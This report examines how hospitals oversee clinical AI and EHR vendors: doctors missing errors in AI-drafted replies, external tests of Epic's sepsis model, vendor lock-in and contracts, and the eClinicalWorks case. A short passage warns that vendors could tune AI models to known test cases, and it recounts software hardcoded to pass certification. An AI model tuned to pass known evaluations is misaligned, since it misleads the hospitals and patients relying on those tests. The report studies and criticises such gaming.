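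Protected time would help with hurried reading, but it is expensive. If each of the 5 million messages a year at BJC and WashU had a draft that took an extra 30 seconds to check, checking would add about 42,000 hours of work a year, or some 20 full-time jobs. The extra checking would also reduce the time savings that hospitals advertise. Memorial Hermann (2026), a Texas hospital system, reports that clinicians who start from Epic's draft save nine seconds per comment on a test result. At UC San Diego, doctors with drafts spent about 22% longer reading and saved no significant time on replying.

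Doctors who send AI drafts without reading them will save the most time, so managers who track only time saved will reward the weakest reviewers. The same problem would arise if managers judged nurses by how rarely they override a scan.

Planted errors would show whether reviewers are catching mistakes. The hospital would add faulty drafts for invented patients to doctors' inboxes, block them from being sent, and tell each doctor afterwards what the error was. Ratwani says MedStar is building a recurring test of its AI tools, modeled on Leapfrog's. Such a test could include the doctors as well as the software. Ratwani stresses that the simulation was not meant to trick physicians, and a hospital that punished doctors for missing planted errors would soon lose their cooperation. Planted errors might also keep doctors alert, but the simulation gives little reason to expect this, because errors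 were common in it and most doctors missed them.

The results would give the hospital a catch rate, the share of faulty drafts that reviewers correct. Hospitals cannot infer this rate from how much doctors edit, since many of Biro's doctors edited a draft and left the error in. Hospitals also need a fairly large test to estimate it precisely. If doctors catch 15 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could be from about 51% to 91%. If they catch 75 of 100, the range narrows to about 65% to 83%. A clinic can collect 100 results in a few months, but an individual doctor probably can't, so the rate is better for judging the review process than for ranking doctors.

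Few researchers have prioritized measurement. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 papers, found 24 that proposed explainable AI and only six that proposed continued monitoring. Explanations may help, but The Regulatory Review notes that even with them, clinicians often fail to spot flawed models.

### What to show before counting a reviewer as a safeguard

A commentary by researchers at Duke and Erasmus MC, summarized in Duke Health's *Comment*, sets four conditions for meaningful oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. A hospital could meet all four and still have doctors who miss most errors, so it needs results as well. Before it counts a doctor's approval as a safeguard, it should be able to show:

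- which errors the doctor is supposed to catch, and that the doctor has the information to recognize them
- how long doctors spend on each draft on an ordinary working day
- the catch rate for each serious type of error, including omissions, and how often doctors make a correct draft worse
- how many dangerous replies will still reach patients, and who has accepted that number
- what catch rate would lead the hospital to switch the drafts off, and who would give the order

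If an AI tool drafts 10,000 replies a month for a hospital, 1% of the drafts are dangerous, and doctors catch a third of those, about 67 dangerous replies go out every month. Individual doctors see only their own inboxes, so the tool's accountable owner should know that figure and be able to reduce it by limiting which messages get drafts or by turning the tool off.

Hospitals also need to retest the catch rate whenever the vendor changes the model, since doctors' habits will reflect the old one. Until a hospital has measured the rate, it is prudent to judge the tool as if nobody reviewed its drafts, while still asking doctors to read them. Some hospitals already have to judge AI this way. Epic's *Community Health Network Adopts Emmie, an AI Assistant in MyChart to Enhance* (2026) describes the company's assistant Emmie, which immediately answers patients' questions about their records. This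 leaves no time for a doctor to approve the answers.

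## The Epic sepsis model

If a hospital can't count on its doctors to catch an AI tool's errors, it needs to know how often the tool is wrong. Hundreds of US hospitals started using Epic's model for predicting sepsis before anyone independent of the company had published a test of it. In 2021, researchers at one of those hospitals reported that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Epic released a better version the next year, but in August 2025 more than 100 organizations were still using the original.

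### How the model works and how it spread

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About 1.7 million US adults get it each year, and common signs such as fever and a fast heartbeat also occur in other conditions, according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, from the federal research institute NHLBI. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in deaths. No single test confirms sepsis, so doctors often have to start treatment before they are sure of the diagnosis.

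Epic built and tested the first version of its model on 405,000 patient encounters, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model is a penalized logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. Its inputs include age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and procedures. The software recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches the hospital's chosen threshold. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

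Hospitals had good reasons to want such a model. One in three patients who die in a hospital has sepsis, and federal agencies judge hospitals on how they handle it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model also came from the company that already supplied their records software. Fierce Healthcare reported in *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* that 170 Epic customers were using it by 2021.

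UCHealth, a Colorado hospital system, licensed the model in 2017 and tested it at five hospitals. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) reported that the model predicted sepsis better than UCHealth's existing early warning score. But patients reached the alert threshold a median of seven hours after their first lactate test, a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. The model was therefore often flagging patients the staff may already have noticed. One of the nine authors worked for Epic, so the company had some access to this finding two years before the model became controversial.

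### The test at Michigan

In June 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and other researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent test. They examined 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan's academic medical center between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or about 7%. The results at Michigan's threshold of 6 were as follows.

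| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It flagged 6,971 hospital stays, or 18% of the total. Sepsis occurred in 843 of the flagged stays, so the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that were correct, was 12%.

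Alerts were somewhat informative, since a patient with an alert had a 12% chance of sepsis, compared with about 5% for a patient without one. But a nurse could not rely on the absence of an alert to rule out sepsis, because most patients with sepsis had no alert.

Both measures depend on the threshold. If a hospital raises it, the model usually gives fewer false alarms but misses more cases. To judge a model independently of the threshold, researchers use the AUC, or area under the curve. The curve plots the share of sepsis cases caught against the share of other patients wrongly flagged, at every threshold. The AUC is also the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

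The Michigan researchers measured an AUC of 0.63, while Epic's internal documents gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83. An AUC of 0.63 means that, given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model would rank the patient with sepsis higher 63% of the time. Tech Brew (2021) misread this as the model being correct 63% of the time. Clinicians who received the alerts would have found 12% of them correct.

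### Epic's reply and the definition of sepsis

Epic disputed the findings. In the statement that Jercich quotes, the company said the researchers had used a "hypothetical" configuration with a low threshold. Epic said this threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, but attending physicians and nurses would need a higher one. It also said each health system had to set its own thresholds. According to Fierce Healthcare, Epic said hospital administrators could see the model's full formula.

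Epic was right that different staff need different thresholds. But *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Michigan's threshold was within Epic's recommended range and that the hospital's operations committee had chosen it for real alerts. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model, which caught a third of the cases, would then have caught even fewer. Changing the threshold could not have improved the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

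Epic also argued that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. The researchers used the same number as a criticism. Those 183 patients were the 7% of sepsis cases in which the model gave an alert and the patient had not received antibiotics in time. The model flagged 6,971 stays, so staff would have had to assess about 38 patients to find each of the 183. That could be worthwhile if an assessment takes a minute and staff still take the alert seriously after dozens of false alarms.

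The deeper disagreement was about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Singh told the University of Michigan that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. Epic had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan team instead used criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong on its own terms. Dutta and colleagues report an AUC of 0.83 from another study that relied on billing codes, which is at the top of Epic's range.

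Timing greatly affects the results. Suppose a man with pneumonia gets worse at noon. His doctor suspects sepsis and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. The antibiotics are one of the model's inputs, so his score rises and triggers an alert at one o'clock. At three o'clock, his test results meet the formal criteria for sepsis. An ordinary evaluation would record that the model predicted sepsis two hours early, although the doctor was already treating it before the alert.

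Kamran and colleagues measured how much of the first version's accuracy came from cases like this. They calculated the model's accuracy on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
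| Only those before clinicians ordered tests or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model did no better than chance. Part of the drop came from having less information early in a stay, since a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. But Epic's model fell further, which suggests that it relied partly on decisions doctors had already made.

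Michigan's definition was more useful for a hospital deciding whether to turn the model on. An alert helps most when clinicians have not yet noticed the sepsis, but a model can score well mainly by detecting signs that they already suspect it.

### Version 2

Epic says it began developing a new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper appeared, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*. It released this model, version 2, in 2022. Version 2 combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, so it can use combinations of signs that a fixed set of weights would miss. Epic also adopted a more common definition of when sepsis begins and recommended training the model on each hospital's own data before use, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*.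 If a hospital follows this recommendation, its staff help build the model instead of only choosing a setting.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four health systems: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Georgia and MetroHealth in Cleveland. All four had trained the model on their own patients. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers found the score threshold at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

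| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis who get an alert | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 1 did much worse on the same patients, with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 7% to 14%. Version 2's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

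Most alerts were false, even at MetroHealth, because sepsis is rare. Of every 1,000 patients there, about 18 had sepsis, and the model caught 11 of them. It also flagged about 39 (4%) of the other 982, so only about a fifth of its alerts were correct. OHSU's version was worse at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it, but a larger share of its alerts were correct because 64 of every 1,000 patients there had sepsis. A hospital therefore cannot use the AUC alone to predict how many false alarms its staff will see.

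These figures may overstate the model's accuracy because the researchers' definition counts a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians order cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt them to do so. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but found that the rate of sepsis did not change after the hospitals switched models. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital system, by hiding the scores from clinicians. They ran a locally trained version 2 on 198,494 encounters and measured an AUC of 0.89 and, at 60% sensitivity, a positive predictive value of 20%. Both were at least as good as the figures Epic had reported for version 2.

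A more serious problem is that most of these figures count each patient once, while clinicians receive alerts one at a time. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, analyzed 31,951 hospital stays at Tufts Medicine both ways. When they used each patient's highest score, version 2 had an AUC of 0.86 and gave six false alerts for every correct one. When they judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and false alerts rose to 24 for every correct one.

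Tufts used the general version of the model without local training, which probably explains some of that drop. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC for individual predictions was still 0.84. But Wong and colleagues also found that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis in the next 12 hours, even with local training.

Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts for a period after the first, such as eight hours. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. An early false alarm can silence a later correct one, possibly when the patient most needs it. A hospital should test its silencing rule together with the model, since staff will experience both.

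It is not yet clear whether either version saves lives. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study of Epic's model that suggests better outcomes. In that study, the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced an alert based on version 1. But the study compared the periods before and after the alert and identified patients from billing codes. If the alert led staff to record more mild cases as sepsis, the death rate would fall even if no more patients survived.

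### Why one threshold cannot serve every hospital

Across the four health systems, the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory. Michigan would have missed more cases with Emory's threshold, and Emory would have caught more cases with Michigan's but sent many more false alarms. Epic suggests 25 as a starting point for evaluating the model, according to Tuttle and colleagues. At that threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases and the other three would have caught more.

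The thresholds differ partly because the score is not a probability. A score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis, and after local training the same score can indicate different levels of risk at different hospitals.

Hospitals also differ in the patients they treat. Version 2 seems better at predicting sepsis that begins before a patient arrives than sepsis that develops during a long, complicated stay. Michigan and OHSU, which treat many complex cases, had the lowest AUCs. Laboratory speed also matters, because the model's scores are unreliable in the first hour if a patient has no blood count. Wong and colleagues had to exclude 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases for this reason, but only 10% of Emory's.

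Version 1's performance also varied by hospital, with an AUC between 0.54 and 0.72 at nine hospitals in one network. It did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A threshold of 6 flagged 18% of hospital stays at Michigan. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found that the same threshold flagged only 4.9% of encounters at two county emergency departments in Texas.

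A single threshold may not suit a whole hospital. At Mass General Brigham, the best balance between missed cases and false alarms was at a score of 9 for all patients and 18 for those admitted through the emergency department. The right threshold also depends on how staff are expected to respond. A hospital can accept more false alarms if an alert only adds a name to a nurse's watchlist than if it interrupts a doctor or prompts antibiotics.

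Someone at each hospital therefore has to choose the threshold, which is partly a value judgment about how many missed sepsis cases the hospital will accept to spare its staff false alarms. A data scientist can calculate the tradeoff, but a clinical leader who answers for the results should choose the threshold.

### How many hospitals test models on their own patients

Other Epic products besides the sepsis model have also done worse in outside tests. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 studies covering more than 2.3 million patients.

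| Epic model | AUC reported by Epic | Combined AUC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death within a year | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Epic's figure for the deterioration model was accurate, so vendors' figures are not always inflated. But a hospital could not have known which of the five to trust without testing them. Results varied widely among sites, so the averages are a poor guide to any one hospital. The sepsis figure comes from only three studies, two of which examined overlapping periods at Michigan.

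Local validation means testing a model on an organization's own patients and data before relying on it. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals at least to run a model silently first, so that it produces scores nobody acts on. Mass General Brigham's test shows what this involves:

1. Staff matched each of the model's inputs to the hospital's own records and trained it on about 250,000 earlier encounters.
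2. They ran it silently for almost six months on new patients.
3. They compared its scores with three definitions of sepsis, and checked 35 records by hand to confirm that their software applied the definitions correctly.
4. They calculated missed cases, false alarms and hours of warning at many thresholds, and repeated the analysis for different groups of patients.

The third step mattered because the model's measured performance depended on the definition of sepsis. At a threshold of 9, the positive predictive value was 11.4% under the definition Epic had used to train the model, 6.8% under one based on Medicare's quality measure, and 5.9% under the CDC's. A hospital that hopes to improve its Medicare results should therefore expect more false alarms under Medicare's definition than under Epic's.

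Many hospitals have skipped this kind of test. In a 2023 survey, 65% of US hospitals used predictive models in their EHRs, and 61% of those had checked the models' accuracy on their own data, according to MedTech Dive. So about a quarter of all hospitals used models without checking their accuracy locally. Only 44% of hospitals with models had tested them for bias, a gap the Association of Health Care Journalists discusses in *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025).

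The figures for 2024 look better. The share of hospitals using predictive AI rose to 71%, according to the federal technology policy office ASTP. Of those hospitals, 82% had evaluated accuracy, 74% had checked for bias and 79% had monitored a model after launch, Healthcare Dive reported. Some of the increase may come from differences in what the two analyses counted. The figures are also self-reported, and the American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) notes that the depth of evaluation varies. For example, a hospital that ran a six-month silent test and one that looked at a few dozen alerts could both have reported evaluating a model.

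Hospitals also differ in what they can afford. Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* reports that in 2024, 86% of hospitals in larger systems used predictive models, compared with 37% of independent ones, and 80% of hospitals using predictive AI had models from their EHR vendor. A small hospital with no data scientists is probably the most likely to accept the vendor's settings, and it is the least able to find out if they are wrong.

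### Whose job it was to retire version 1

In May 2025, Epic reported that 125 organizations were using version 1 and 78 were using version 2, according to Dutta and colleagues. Wong and colleagues report that by August, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals had version 2, but more than 100 organizations still had version 1. This was about three years after Epic released version 2 and four years after the Michigan paper.

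STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that so many alerts were false that doctors ignored them or some hospitals turned them off. Epic's counts do not show how the remaining organizations used version 1. Some may have set a high alert threshold, or shown the score in the chart without an interruptive alert.

Wong and colleagues state that all four health systems, including Michigan, used version 1 for real alerts until they adopted version 2. Michigan's data on version 2 begin in November 2024, so its clinicians seem to have received alerts from the old model for more than three years after their own colleagues had shown how poorly it worked. Michigan's delay is the most surprising, and lack of information can't explain it. The researchers could measure the model's performance, but an operations committee had set the alert threshold,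 and publishing a paper did not oblige anyone to make a decision.

A hospital can have reasonable grounds for keeping a weak model for a while. Guidelines strongly recommend screening hospital patients for sepsis, so a hospital that turns off version 1 needs a replacement. The four health systems depended on these alerts for patient care, which is why Wong and colleagues could not run both versions silently side by side. Moving to version 2 also takes work. According to Patel and colleagues, Epic recommends training it on at least 35,000 encounters, which a small hospital might need several years to collect. Version 1 also did much better at some sites than at others, so a hospital that had tested it and liked the results could sensibly have waited to switch.

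These arguments justify a delay that someone has chosen and can explain, but not leaving a model on because nobody has reviewed it. As with drug alerts, a committee also risks more blame for removing a warning than for keeping it. The American Hospital Association reports that most hospitals divide responsibility for evaluating AI among several parties. This brings in more expertise, but each party can assume that retiring a model is someone else's job.

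Epic was in the best position to see the whole problem. It knew which version each customer had, and it had built the replacement to be more accurate. It could have sent each customer a comparison of the two versions and an end date for version 1 support. But Epic could not see what hospital staff did with the alerts, and switching version 1 off remotely could have left some hospitals with no sepsis screening.

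The final decision should therefore belong to one person at the hospital, the model's accountable owner. When a vendor releases a replacement, the owner should have a fixed period, perhaps six months, to test it silently against the current version. The owner would then switch to the replacement, turn the model off, or record why the hospital is keeping the current version and when it will review that decision. Epic should have to notify the owner by name, and the test period would start with that notice. Epic should also help small hospitals with the testing, since it profits from their use of its software and has the data scientists they lack.

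Hospitals will need the same rule for version 2. The model stays fixed after a hospital trains it, while patients, laboratory tests and treatments change. Dutta and colleagues saw no decline in accuracy at Mass General Brigham, but they followed the model for less than six months, and hospitals used version 1 for years.

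## Dependence on record vendors

A hospital can turn off a sepsis model it doesn't trust, but it cannot easily switch vendors, because the company that supplies the model usually supplies the hospital's electronic health records too. Switching takes years and can cost a large hospital system more than a billion dollars. Vendors know this, so hospitals have little bargaining power when they ask one to fix a fault, share test results or accept some of the blame for an injury.

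### How lock-in forms

Patient data is the first obstacle. The chart of the woman who takes warfarin includes pages of typed notes and her dose, which is stored as a drug code, a number and a unit. Each vendor arranges such entries differently, so staff who move her chart have to match every field in the old record to one in the new. Information without a matching field may end up in a block of text that drug alerts cannot read. Certified EHRs can export a standard summary of a patient's care, but Huang, Koppel and colleagues (2020) point out in *Transitions from One Electronic Health Record to Another* that the summary covers only a limited set of data, and that even certified products differ enough in how they fill it in to prevent accurate transfers.

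A hospital that changes vendors also has to redo most of its own configuration. Its staff may have spent ten years writing order sets, setting dose limits and deciding which alerts to show. The Leapfrog scores suggest that this work affects safety more than the choice of vendor does.

An EHR also exchanges data with laboratory machines, pharmacy robots, heart monitors, billing software and outside suppliers. Huang and colleagues describe hospitals linking hundreds of such systems, many of them old, to a new record. Someone has to rebuild and test each interface, because a broken one can stop a blood result from reaching the doctor.

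Staff habits also tie a hospital to its vendor. Thousands of doctors and nurses know where to find things in the old system, and they work more slowly until they learn the new one. Finally, contracts run for years, and a hospital that leaves early may have to keep paying the old vendor.

Most of hospitals' dependence on record vendors comes from sensible decisions. A hospital that carefully tailors its record system gets a better system, but it also loses more if it switches vendors.

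Hospitals do switch vendors, however. Between 2003 and 2008, more than 30% of surveyed hospitals changed vendors or replaced a homegrown system with a vendor's, according to Huang and colleagues. They suggest that hospitals may have switched because the software was still immature. After the federal payments for EHRs began, many hospitals had to switch because a large hospital system bought them and imposed its own EHR, or because their vendor closed or stopped supporting the product. A vendor has little reason to fear losing a customer over a poor safety record if customers mostly leave for other reasons.

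### What leaving costs

Huang and colleagues put the initial cost of a new EHR at up to hundreds of millions of dollars, and sometimes more than $1 billion to $2 billion for larger systems. The hospital pays for software, equipment, consultants and training. It also keeps paying for the old record during the switch, and often for years afterwards so that staff can look up old charts. In the authors' own experience, new systems need more IT staff, although vendors often promise they will need fewer. Some moves required dozens to hundreds of extra people.

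They found few systematic studies. Most of the literature is by staff describing their own hospital's move to a new record system, so it is better evidence of what can go wrong than of what usually goes wrong.

Vanderbilt had built much of its own electronic record over two decades, but the company that supported its order entry software was about to end that support. Vanderbilt moved to Epic in November 2017, and after the launch it had a backlog of more than 4,000 help tickets. That number alone doesn't show how much danger patients were in, because a ticket can be about a forgotten password or a drug order that has disappeared, and someone has to read all of them to find the urgent ones.

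Brigham and Women's Hospital adopted Epic in 2015, when its parent company, Partners HealthCare, was replacing its own software. The hospital finished that year tens of millions of dollars short of its budget and attributed part of the gap to the new record system. Such a shortfall is hard to plan for because it includes income lost while staff work slowly, as well as the bills the hospital pays.

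Partners also lost some of the protection its old software had given patients. The old system showed a drug interaction alert as soon as the doctor chose a drug, and the doctor had to respond to each alert. Epic showed all the alerts together when the doctor signed the orders, after the doctor had decided what to order, and let the doctor dismiss them all at once. Huang and colleagues report that the alerts became much less effective. No budget would include that loss, and a hospital would discover it only by measuring how well the alerts worked before and after the move.

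Moving the data can injure patients directly. One conversion error doubled a patient's drug dose. At another organization, managers decided not to transfer patients' allergy lists and asked clinicians to review allergies with each patient instead. Many lists were still out of date after several appointments, and the case ended in an adverse event. The managers' decision left clinicians to do the work during appointments that were already full.

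These costs do not make leaving impossible. Huang and colleagues note that the bond ratings of hospitals that change EHRs do not generally fall. But Vanderbilt and Partners are wealthy institutions with their own informatics experts, and even the federal government has struggled to change vendors at the Department of Veterans Affairs. A small hospital's threat to leave is therefore not very believable.

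### Contracts that shifted blame and kept faults secret

In a 2009 JAMA commentary, *Health Care Information Technology Vendors' "Hold Harmless" Clause*, Ross Koppel, who led the barcode study, and David Kreda described how vendors used this bargaining power. Many contracts freed the vendor from liability for injuries its software caused, even when the hospital had followed the instructions and the vendor already knew about the fault. Vendors argued that doctors, nurses and pharmacists are trained professionals, or "learned intermediaries" in legal terms, who should notice when a computer is wrong.

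Suppose a software fault shows a patient's warfarin dose as 10 mg instead of 1 mg, and a nurse gives it. Under a hold harmless clause, the hospital and its staff would bear the cost of the patient's injury. The vendor could have known for months that other hospitals had reported the same fault.

Other clauses stopped hospitals from warning each other. Vendors treated their screens as intellectual property, so a doctor who showed colleagues elsewhere a picture of a confusing order screen could be breaking the contract. Koppel and Kreda did not measure how common these clauses were. In 2015, Politico reported that it had obtained 11 hospital contracts with large vendors, and that all but one could keep large amounts of information about the software from the public.

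Vendors reasonably argue that they cannot answer for settings a hospital chooses, such as its alerts and default doses. At UCSF, for example, the hospital had set the dose box to milligrams per kilogram. But vendors are still responsible for faults in their own code, and their argument about settings is no reason for secrecy. If two hospitals cannot compare screenshots, each may conclude that its own staff made a mistake.

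Hospitals are now in a similar position with AI. When a hospital requires a doctor to approve every AI draft, the vendor can again say that a trained professional should have caught any error, even though most of the doctors in Biro's simulation missed such errors.

### The Cures Act and its slow enforcement

Congress addressed both secrecy and control over data in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. The act prohibits information blocking, which ONC's *Enforcement Alert* defines, in essence, as anything likely to obstruct or seriously discourage the access, sharing or use of electronic health information. The ban covers developers of certified health software, networks that exchange records, and healthcare providers. It has exceptions, including some that protect privacy and security.

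The act also requires developers, as a condition of certification, to let people talk about their products. ONC's 2020 regulations protect communication about a product's usability, security and ability to exchange data, and about users' experience with it. Developers may set only limited conditions on sharing screenshots. They cannot enforce older contract clauses that conflict with the rule or restrict reports to government agencies about safety hazards. The condition does not ban hold harmless clauses, so a hospital can still have to pay for an injury caused by a fault in the product.

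The rules on data took a long time to have any force.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2016 | Congress passes the act |
| April 2021 | The information blocking rules take effect |
| September 2023 | Developers and exchange networks become liable for fines |
| Mid-2024 | Providers become liable for reduced Medicare payments |
| September 2025 | The health department declares enforcement a priority |
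| February 2026 | ONC starts sending letters of nonconformity to EHR developers |

The later dates come from Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm. The inspector general can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, according to HHS OIG's *Information Blocking*, and the developer can also lose its certification. But when the health department announced its "crackdown" in 2025, the inspector general had not made any investigation or penalty public, according to McDermott's *HHS announces information blocking enforcement "crackdown"*. By February 2026 the government had received nearly 1,600 complaints, according to Mondaq's *The Wait Is Over*. These are only allegations, and some may concern hospitals instead of vendors. Still, vendors had little reason to change when the government threatened fines for years without imposing any.

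The law may have had some effect anyway. In July 2026, ONC said that fewer companies might be impeding the flow of data, though some could be doing so often (reported in Olsen, 2026, *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking*). That finding relies on exchange networks' own reports, and they cannot always tell whether a refusal was unlawful.

The exceptions make this hard to judge. A vendor that refuses to connect an outside tool can say the tool is a security risk, and sometimes it will be. In March 2025 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an order against PointClickCare, which sells records software to nursing homes. The company had blocked Real Time Medical Systems, which analyzes nursing home records to find residents who are getting worse, with puzzles meant to stop automated programs. Some of the puzzles were impossible to solve. PointClickCare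 said it was protecting its system's security and performance, but the courts found that it had probably broken the information blocking rules. Real Time got this result by suing, and most hospitals would hesitate to sue the company that runs their records.

### How eClinicalWorks passed its certification test

Federal certification was supposed to assure buyers that an EHR worked. In 2017 eClinicalWorks, which sold EHR software mainly to doctors' practices, agreed to pay $155 million to settle a case about how it had obtained that certification.

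One requirement was that the software could look up standard drug codes, so that a prescription sent to a pharmacy would identify the right drug. According to the Justice Department, the company knew that the test would use 16 codes, and typed those into the program instead of giving it access to the full list. The program then passed. The government also alleged that the software did not reliably check for drug interactions, record orders for scans or keep an accurate log of what users did. Doctors who bought it had claimed federal payments for using a certified record, without knowing that it did not meet the standard. The company settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

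Brendan Delaney, a technician who had installed the software for New York City, found the problems that the certifier had missed and sued on the government's behalf. As a customer's employee who used the product every day, he was better placed to notice them than a tester with a fixed list, which is why contracts that silence users are so damaging.

The settlement was unusual because it held individuals responsible for the software. Three executives shared liability for nearly all the money, and a developer and two project managers paid smaller amounts. The company also had to offer customers free updates and, if they wanted to leave, a free transfer of their data to another vendor.

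AI developers could make the same thing happen without meaning to. If a vendor knows which cases a hospital will use to test a model, it can tune the model to do well on those cases while it still does poorly on others. A hospital should choose its own test patients and not show them to the vendor beforehand.

### Epic's market share and the lawsuits against it

About 42.3% of US acute care hospitals used Epic in 2025, according to Sacra's investor research report *Epic Interoperability Antitrust Risk*. The research firm KLAS put Oracle Health, which bought Cerner in 2022, at about 23% at the end of 2024, and Meditech at about 15%. Epic's share of hospital beds was higher, around 55%, because its customers tend to be large. These figures are more than a year old, and Epic had been gaining hospitals while the other two lost them.

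Many hospitals choose Epic because they consider it the best product, and a large market share is not illegal in itself. Plaintiffs in three lawsuits accuse the company of protecting its position unlawfully.

Particle Health, a startup that collects patients' records from many providers, sued Epic in September 2024, accusing it of using its position in records to crush competition in tools for health insurers. In September 2025 a judge dismissed five of the nine claims but let three federal antitrust claims and one about a business contract continue, Healthcare Dive reported. Epic wanted an early ruling on how to define the market, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic, Particle Health spar over scope of discovery in antitrust lawsuit*. The definition could decide the case, since Epic's market share depends on which products count as competitors.

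CureIS Healthcare, which makes software for managed care, sued Epic in May 2025. CureIS says that Epic blocked data CureIS's products needed and pressed shared customers to drop those products. It also says that Epic promoted products Epic had not yet built, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic hit with lawsuit alleging anticompetitive practices*. A hospital that expects its EHR vendor to release a similar tool soon, perhaps at a lower price, has a reason not to buy a rival's.

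Texas sued Epic in state court in December 2025. PYMNTS quotes the state's claim that Epic controls who can use hospitals' data, when, and on what terms, which Epic strongly disputes. Texas also accuses Epic of charging hospitals more if they do not use it exclusively and of making it expensive to leave, according to HFMA's *Epic lawsuit filed by Texas aims to help health system finances* (2026). The state wants damages and changes to the company's structure to restore competition, according to The Source on Healthcare Price and Competition's *Litigation & Enforcement Highlights*.

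The Texas and CureIS cases were still pending in July 2026. Particle's partial success means only that some of its claims were strong enough to continue, and all three plaintiffs have an interest in describing Epic's conduct as harshly as they can. A hospital choosing an AI tool this year cannot wait for the verdicts, but it can check its existing contract for fees or conditions that penalize it for buying from another vendor.

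### AI sold inside the record

Most hospitals that use predictive AI already get models from their EHR vendor. According to a headline in HIT Consultant, 71% of health systems in a Redesign Health study had an "Epic-first" strategy for buying AI. Redesign Health sets up healthcare startups, many of which would like hospitals to buy from vendors other than Epic.

Hospitals have good reasons to look at the EHR vendor's product first. If a hospital wants AI to draft replies to patients, the vendor can put the draft in the inbox doctors already use. An outside company needs an interface that reads both the message and the chart, and the hospital needs another contract and security review. The vendor's tool can also use new data as soon as it enters the chart. An outside tool that receives updates once an hour might miss a blood result that came back ten minutes ago.

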